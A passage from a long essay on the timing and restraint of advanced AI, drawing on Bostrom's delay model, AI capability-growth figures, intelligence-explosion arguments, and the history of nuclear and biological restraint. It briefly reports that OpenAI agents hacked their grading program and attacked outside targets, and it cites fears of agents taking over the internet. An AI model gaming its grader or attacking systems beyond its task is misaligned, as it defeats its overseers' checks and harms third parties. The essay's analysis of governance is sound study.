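| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
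| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting is pointless when research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough when research works very fast. The longest delays make sense between these extremes, as Bostrom also finds in his calculations. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, while expecting life to be much better after a success shortens it.

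Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and they make moderate progress. Once it is built, he expects several weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress. After that, the easier problems run out. In many of his cases, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it.

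Bostrom's plan takes Amodei's reasoning further. Amodei wants to slow down before models reach critical capability, while Bostrom would often wait to slow down until the system exists. That works only if the developer can keep an undeployed system under control. OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets in 2026 while trying to hack the program that graded them, so a system can do harm before anyone releases it. Bostrom's plan also requires every company with such a system to delay its launch when launching is most tempting.

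In another version, he drops the fixed date and developers learn about the risk from repeated tests. A system with a risk of 95% fails 95% of the time, so a few tests will usually expose it. Systems with risks of 10% and 20% pass 90% and 80% of the time, so a pass does little to tell them apart. The best policy is to launch soon if the system passes repeatedly and to keep working on it if it fails. An agreement that fixes the length of a pause in advance can't adjust to test results.

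The results change a lot if future generations count. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and thinks all non-AI causes together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. They would replace *m*₀ with 0.1% and drop *m*₁. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from about nine years to about 38.

Bostrom left this perspective for later work. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom warns that his results do not by themselves imply a policy, because nobody controls the date. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, people who conclude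 that an early pause was pointless may refuse a later one that they need.

### Faster progress makes the window shorter

How long people have to decide depends partly on how fast AI improves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. It expresses that length as the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every *d* days, then during a delay of *w* days it would otherwise have grown by a factor of

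2^(w/d)

Something that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 1.27 in six weeks and by a factor of eight in a year.

Nobody knows the doubling time very precisely. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 for the period since 2019. METR later corrected an error that had raised some recent values by up to a fifth. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the most capable models are the hardest to place on the trend.

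The last column of the table below shows how long AI would take to go from tasks that take a person one working day (8 hours) to tasks that take one working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Growth in six weeks | Growth in a year | From a day's task to a year's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.39 times | 17 times | 1.9 years |
| 4 months | 1.27 times | 8 times | 2.7 years |
| 196 days | 1.16 times | 3.6 times | 4.3 years |

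Suppose alignment research becomes useful at the start of this range and AI becomes dangerous at the end. If negotiators began work on an agreement only when the research became useful, and took three years to prepare it, the agreement would arrive in time only at the slowest rate. A delay of a given length holds back more capability when AI is improving quickly, but it gives safety researchers the same amount of extra time.

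The length of the tasks an AI system can complete is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is, because a system could be good at long programming projects and poor at deceiving people, or the reverse.

### Whether AI is already shortening the time left

All of these figures assume a steady doubling time, but recursive self-improvement could shorten it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* presents a paper from September 2026 that warns of years of progress compressed into months or less. The paper's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced systems. If AI could do their jobs, developers could run enough copies to match the work of millions more researchers. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that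 the signatories want governments to act.

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But people still chose the research goals and checked the results, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

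Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether this feedback can keep AI accelerating without extra researchers or chips. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale the last term is about 6.5, so the condition holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%.

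Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is a 9% productivity gain per index point. Over that time, the index score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points, and its engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points is about fourfold. At that rate, each point of capability eventually adds another 0.56 of a point through faster research, which adds another 0.32, and so on. The total levels off at about 2.3 points, including the first. At 15%, each point would add another full point.

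Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true number may be below 9%. But that number is an average, and they believe the effect has been growing. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

A shortage of chips could still slow AI progress. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A million automated researchers would be much less useful if most were waiting for chips to test their ideas.

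*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines another limit on growth, the time each turn of the feedback loop takes. Suppose each generation of AI doubles capability. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, capability would become infinite within a year. If no generation can take less than a month, growth settles at one doubling a month, which is still more than a 4,000-fold increase in a year. So even if runaway growth in the mathematical sense is hard to reach, capability could still grow far too fast for a legislature to respond, or for people who need three years to negotiate an agreement.

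The change may also be hard to see. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the feedback can begin to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates, and fast progress can occur without such feedback. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. That could be true even if the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. The window is quite likely shrinking, but the evidence doesn't show how fast. Governments that wait for an obvious acceleration may have very little time left when they see one.

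### The objection that AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any short period will be decisive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world over decades. A company may improve a model in months, but a hospital still has to test it, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Factories took several decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganise production around the motors.

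Narayanan and Kapoor expect harms to appear mostly gradually, and they think people can correct them as they go. They would rather make society better at absorbing shocks than restrict who can build AI, because they worry that restrictions would concentrate power.

Evidence from 2026 supports them fairly well on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. At least 20 American data centre projects were also cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

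AI companies are adopting their own systems much faster than hospitals are. They don't need a hospital's approval to give an AI agent more of their research, and they can quickly check whether a program runs or a model's score improves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is more likely to accelerate soon on such easily checked work than across the whole economy. If so, slow progress in hospitals would be poor evidence of how fast AI is progressing inside AI companies.

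Slow adoption also gives less protection against a system that causes harm before anyone buys it. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had not adopted them. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet, though he accepts that these attacks did minimal damage. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that companies usually learn from accidents of this size.

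Their view therefore seems strongest for jobs and ordinary commercial use, where governments can adjust their policies over many years. It is weaker for decisions about what a company may build and run in its own data centres. Even there, there may not be one decisive moment. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that at each stage developers need enough time to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. If so, they must meet each of a series of deadlines.

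## Nuclear weapons: scientists' secrecy, the failed plan of 1946 and the later treaties

People who ask whether the world could control AI often look to the history of nuclear weapons. Scientists and governments tried to control these weapons before anyone had built one, while only one country had them, and after several countries did. The attempts had very different results, partly because the technical facts differed each time.

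### Szilard's campaign to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933. He thought a neutron might make an atomic nucleus release two more neutrons, each of which could do the same to another nucleus. Such a *chain reaction* could release an enormous amount of energy. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share such results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think this premature until "it will be too late to take any action".

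Szilard's colleagues had good reason to think it premature. Nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that worked this way, and he planned to start his search among the wrong elements. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian, calls Szilard half crank and half visionary.

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. This *fission* could sustain a chain reaction only if it released enough new neutrons. If each fission causes *k* more on average, one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* rounds. In ten rounds, the reaction shrinks to about a third of its size if *k* is 0.9 and grows about a thousandfold if *k* is 2.

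In February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie that he might soon cable to propose secrecy. Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris was one of the few that could look for these neutrons. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), no cable came for weeks and the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to hold their papers back when Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller outvoted him.

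Szilard and his friends then asked other laboratories to do the same. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Friendly laboratories would exchange the manuscripts privately. By early April a rival group in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal, and leading British physicists had agreed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted it would work.

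Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away, and his team might lose research money if somebody else published first. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep such an unusual promise, especially since the request came from two refugees and neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it. An American news report had wrongly suggested that the main discovery was already public. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, attributes the refusal to a letter sent to a physics journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

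On 22 April the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). German physicists wrote to their education ministry and War Office about it, and George Thomson warned the British government. If Joliot-Curie had agreed to wait, the official projects that followed would probably have started later, though perhaps only by months. The French had already announced in March that fission releases neutrons, and a German laboratory could eventually have counted them.

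The campaign did better in 1940. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper suggesting that a reactor could produce a new element that would also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. In June, as Germany was defeating France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published about fission.

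Breit needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory. Breit also promised the physicists that they would get credit later. But the war probably made the biggest difference. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

### Did secrecy keep Germany from building a reactor?

The most valuable result the Americans withheld may have been a measurement of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main choices were heavy water, which was very scarce, and carbon in the form of graphite. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he did so after a senior colleague sided with Szilard.

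In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thinks the war might conceivably have gone differently if the Americans had published their own measurement of graphite.

Park, Herzele and Koeth argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. It contained roughly seven boron atoms per million. A boron atom absorbs neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so this much boron adds about 140% to the absorption of pure carbon. The table gives absorption in millibarns, a unit of how readily an atom absorbs neutrons, and counts all impurities as boron.

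| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure | Impurities (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American graphite from purer coke (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Graphite made for Fermi's reactor (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | | 3.2 | 0 |

The corrected figures are lower because both sides had used nearly the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, later blamed Bothe for leaving air between the blocks, but Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% air would have raised the result to 17.7, far above what Bothe measured.

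The Americans found better graphite largely by luck. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a company in Pennsylvania that made graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke. By May 1942 Fermi had used this graphite to reach a *k* of 0.995, so a larger pile with slightly purer graphite was likely to work. The government gave the project its highest priority and took over the largest manufacturer's production. Fermi's reactor ran on 2 December. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940 and needed its own coke for steel.

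German records further weaken the case for secrecy. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in Bothe's graphite within months. The army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. If the Germans had seen Fermi's figure in 1940, they might have searched harder for a clean source of carbon, but nobody yet knew how to remove boron from graphite.

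MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a longer study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, since Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein also thinks the campaign had only modest success, and that it mattered more because it created a system for reviewing papers, which grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

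That secrecy did not keep out Soviet spies. The American government even published Smyth's account days after bombing Hiroshima, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

### The American offer of 1946

In 1944 Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate before an arms race began, but neither did. After Hiroshima, proposals for international control became popular, even among some military men, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, to prepare a plan. The committee's technical advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished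 one in March 1946.

The advisers thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended. The advisers proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. A country that secretly ran its own would be breaking the agreement, whatever excuse it gave. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

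Countries could still run power stations using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon objected that this was impractical, and they turned out to be right.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch made it tougher before presenting it on 14 June. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed a Soviet alternative.

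| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and plants | An international authority controls dangerous activities and licenses the rest | Countries keep their own |
| Inspection | Begins with a survey of each country's uranium | A UN committee checks that countries keep the agreement |
| Violations | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, and the veto stays |
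| Order of steps | The United States gives up its bombs late in the process | Countries destroy all bombs within three months |

Baruch made the veto his main public issue. He didn't want a great power to be able to veto its own punishment in the Security Council. Acheson thought this hardly mattered, because a veto couldn't stop the other countries from going to war with a power that broke the treaty, and war was the only serious punishment available. But Baruch had emphasized the issue so much that he had little room to compromise.

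The order of steps was a bigger problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose both immediately, while the United States kept its bombs. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the United States would have had to disarm before it could be sure that nobody else was building a bomb.

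Any inspection thorough enough to rule out a secret bomb would also have exposed a country's military weaknesses. The Soviet Union had more reason to fear this, but the United States also had a weakness to hide. In January 1946 it had about seven atomic bombs, and most American planners didn't know how few there were. One plan from that month assumed that the country had 196.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstentions were effectively a veto, because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union. Talks continued until the first Soviet test in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body, followed in 1957. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000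 nuclear weapons between them.

### Could a different offer have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several things would have been enough to prevent an agreement. Stalin committed himself fully to building a bomb after August 1945, and he opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American leaders wanted to keep the bomb too, because their country had too few soldiers to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion.

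Some of them also overestimated how much time they had. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Groves's mistake about a technical fact made waiting look much safer than it was.

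The best argument that the outcome could have been different starts with an earlier American offer. In 1944 the Soviet Union was still an ally, and Stalin had not yet committed to an all-out bomb programme. Soviet spies already knew about the American project, so a frank conversation would have revealed little new and might have built some trust. The Americans could also have offered matching steps, such as handing over some bombs each time the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories. The historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

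The pessimistic answer seems right for 1946. An offer in 1944 would have had a better chance, but Stalin would still have had to let foreigners inspect his country. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have been enough without radically different relations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Still, the only country with atomic bombs officially offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening new technology and an international crisis can win mainstream support for extreme proposals, though that support may not last. By mid-1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, Truman's administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

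### A test ban that didn't need inspectors

The agreements that later succeeded required much less than the 1946 plan. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive dust over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in milk and children's teeth. In October 1962 the superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

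Underground tests were still legal, largely because the superpowers couldn't agree on how to check for them. Aircraft can collect dust from an atmospheric test far outside the country that carried it out. But a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on the instruments of the time, and inspectors might have to visit the site to tell which it was. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The three governments therefore banned only the tests they could detect from abroad.

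The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China didn't sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A country also doesn't have to test a simple bomb before using it, and the Americans had never tested the design they used on Hiroshima. Without the treaty, the superpowers would probably have kept testing in the atmosphere longer, though public anger might have stopped them eventually.

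### Nine nuclear powers, not twenty-five

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Today nine countries have them, including China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, and they get access to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange. Almost every country has joined. The nuclear security nonprofit NTI notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and that North Korea withdrew in 2003.

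The treaty achieved less than the difference between nine and 25 suggests. Kennedy was warning about what could happen if negotiations failed, and other causes also held the number down.

One was the difficulty of making *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and weapons typically use uranium in which that share has been raised to around 90%. The two main kinds are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by a very small difference in mass. To make plutonium, a country needs a reactor and equipment for handling intensely radioactive fuel. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, five times what Bush had estimated in 1942.

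The difficulty of building a bomb can't explain why West Germany and Japan never built one, or why Sweden did serious research on one and stopped in the 1960s. All three had plenty of engineers and money. Pakistan and North Korea were much poorer and succeeded.

American protection explains some of these cases better. West Germany and Japan relied on the United States to defend them. South Korea and Taiwan started secret weapons work but gave it up under pressure from the Americans, whose support they needed. Israel, India and Pakistan had no comparable guarantee. But protection wasn't always enough, since Britain and France were American allies and still built bombs.

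Export controls slowed some countries down. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporters responded by agreeing on common rules. Even so, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

It is harder to tell how much the NPT added. A member that wants a bomb has to hide its plants or leave openly, and its neighbours have less reason to build bombs of their own if they believe the inspectors. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. But Iraq, also a member, hid a large programme from them until 1991. Countries that didn't much want nuclear weapons were the most willing to sign, so members' compliance is weak evidence that the treaty caused it.

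These causes also depended on one another, like Lewontin's bricklayer and the man who mixed the mortar. Because fissile material is hard to make, inspectors and exporters could concentrate on fairly few plants and parts. If any workshop could produce it, a treaty would probably have achieved very little. But the physics was the same for Sweden and Pakistan, so the difference between them came from political choices and the dangers each country faced. Without the NPT, there would probably be more than nine nuclear powers today, but fewer than 25, because American protection and the cost of fissile material would still have discouraged many governments.

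### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some adapt particular nuclear controls, for example by treating computing power as a counterpart to fissile material. Others revive the idea of an international authority, pointing out that governments seriously considered one in 1946. Some scholars also cite the failure of the Baruch Plan to warn that a rival won't accept an agreement that makes one country's lead permanent.

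The philosopher Ord (2022) points to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project as a warning for AI developers. According to Hatz, Ord rejects the idea that a leading developer could put off safety work until just before it built a very powerful system, because rivals would probably steal the main ideas and leave it little time for that work.

The most common objections concern how the technologies differ. Governments controlled the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies develop most AI. AI is useful throughout the economy, it improves very quickly, and software is easier to copy and hide than uranium. Many scholars therefore doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work, particularly since the IAEA itself has struggled with enforcement. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while Hiroshima had left little doubt about the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe add that accidents with AI are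 probably harder to prevent because AI, unlike a bomb, can learn and adapt.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can show which policies worked for nuclear weapons but wouldn't work for AI.

This is true, but a warning from history also requires the two cases to be somewhat similar. If the Baruch Plan failed mainly because of Stalin, we can learn little from its failure about how China's leaders would respond to an unequal agreement on AI. There is also only one nuclear history, and a single different decision might have changed it. Ord recommends treating nuclear history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" instead of a map.

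The comparison may be weakest on why countries would accept restraint. As in Grace's game, a country could hold back on AI out of self-interest because a misaligned system would be dangerous, a reason for caution that the United States didn't have in 1946. But once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept limits. By contrast, Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

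## Biology: the Asilomar pause, the weapons ban and gene editing

Since 1970, scientists and governments have paused some early genetic engineering, banned biological weapons, and discouraged the editing of human embryos. They are now trying to prevent the creation of a kind of bacterium that nobody can yet make. These efforts at restraint involved similar laboratory skills but had very different results, so they help to show when restraint works.

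### Biologists ask one another to wait

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists feared it might cause cancer in people. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Berg to ask why he wanted to do this. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the worry, discussed it with friends, and gave up that experiment a few months later.

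Berg was working on *recombinant DNA*, which combines DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had given *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy's president asked Berg for advice.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that waiting would delay worthwhile research. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had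 led the work on antibiotic resistance and were giving up that lead by asking for the pause.

Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted roughly seven months, until about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should go ahead under strict rules.

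### Matching the precautions to the risk

The scientists at Asilomar could not measure the dangers, so they made rough estimates and chose precautions to match. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of precaution, each including the precautions of the levels below it.

| Estimated risk | Example | Added precautions |
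|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally swap genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted entry |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
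| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, incinerated exhaust air |

Berg and colleagues advised against some experiments until better containment existed. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

The best technical idea to come out of the Asilomar meeting was to use weakened bacteria, which geneticists realised they could build to die outside the laboratory. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its guidelines in July 1976, it gave each type of experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant an ordinary laboratory strain that was unlikely to settle in the human bowel. At EK2, only about one bacterium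 in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required feeding the bacteria to animals to check this.

A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of barrier worked together. A dense culture has about a billion bacteria per millilitre. If somebody spilled 10 millilitres of an EK2 strain, about 100 bacteria would survive, but a spill of 10 litres would leave 100,000. If physical barriers also stopped all but one bacterium in a million from escaping, the expected number of survivors from the 10 litres would be 0.1. (This assumes that the barriers fail independently, which a careless laboratory could easily make untrue.)

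The NIH could also amend the guidelines, and it relaxed them as researchers gained experience, which is the kind of easy correction Collingridge recommended.

### Why biologists could comply

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six historical cases somewhat similar to AI development in which private parties tried to reduce a technology's risks with little government involvement. Two of them are Asilomar and Szilard's campaign. Such efforts seem more likely when the field is small, the danger is easy to see, and the government looks ready to step in. Support from journals and respected scientists also helps, and the biologists had most of these advantages.

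The NIH also funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could stop funding anyone who ignored its guidelines. An accident would probably have infected laboratory staff first, and Berg had held off partly because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

Even so, some scientists resented the restrictions. At a 1973 safety meeting, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would mean fewer grants and delay the control of cancer, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, opposed the pause by the time of Asilomar.

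The NIH guidelines became harder to follow once scientists were competing to copy the insulin gene. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were working on the rat gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The following year, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human gene had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England. Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided the restriction by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines didn't cover, and announced success first. The NIH had no legal power over companies that didn't take its money.

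AI developers are more like Genentech than like the biologists, who agreed on a pause two years before Genentech was founded. No single funder can make AI developers comply, and they were already competing for enormous revenues before anyone asked them to slow down.

### The danger turned out to be small

MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that the particular dangers that prompted the conference were "effectively nonexistent". Experts still disagree about whether scientists should have known this at the time.

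So the pause probably didn't prevent a disaster. The biologists' situation fits the easy row of the invented table of AI risks, where coordination makes little difference, but they couldn't be sure of that in 1974. A seven-month delay was a fairly small sacrifice for the chance to learn more. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, Berg said in 1977 that the pause had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would decide if he faced the choice again.

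MIRI thinks the Asilomar conference also improved general laboratory safety and plausibly averted regulation. Whether averting regulation was good depends on whether laws would have made the research safer or merely slower, which Grace's study doesn't address.

Critics also objected to who made the decisions. Cobb finds that Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Sixteen journalists and a few lawyers attended, but nobody came from Science for the People, a left-wing group that opposed genetic engineering. The group sent a document, which most participants "just read and threw away", according to Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers. Jonathan King, a member of the group, thought attending would have been "a set-up", with one dissenter among 150 scientists.

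*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the American debate turned over the next two years to regulation and to how much say the public should have. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents then spent months questioning experts and recommended letting the work continue with a few more precautions. This suggests the Asilomar organisers could have involved the public without losing the research.

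The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. One working group at Asilomar wanted a treaty against altering microbes for military use. David Baltimore, another organiser, ruled out discussing the subject in his opening remarks, although he called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and ordered the destruction of its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. In 1980 they confirmed that the promise covers weapons made with recombinant DNA.

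But the convention does not provide for inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Biological weapons inspectors would have had a harder job than nuclear inspectors anyway. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a country needs to keep only a little of it. With unlimited food, a bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. A country could therefore keep a few frozen tubes of bacteria and an ordinary-looking factory until it wanted a weapon.

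The Soviet Union signed the weapons ban in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Cobb notes that a secret project called FERMENT was using recombinant DNA to develop weapons before the scientists met at Asilomar.

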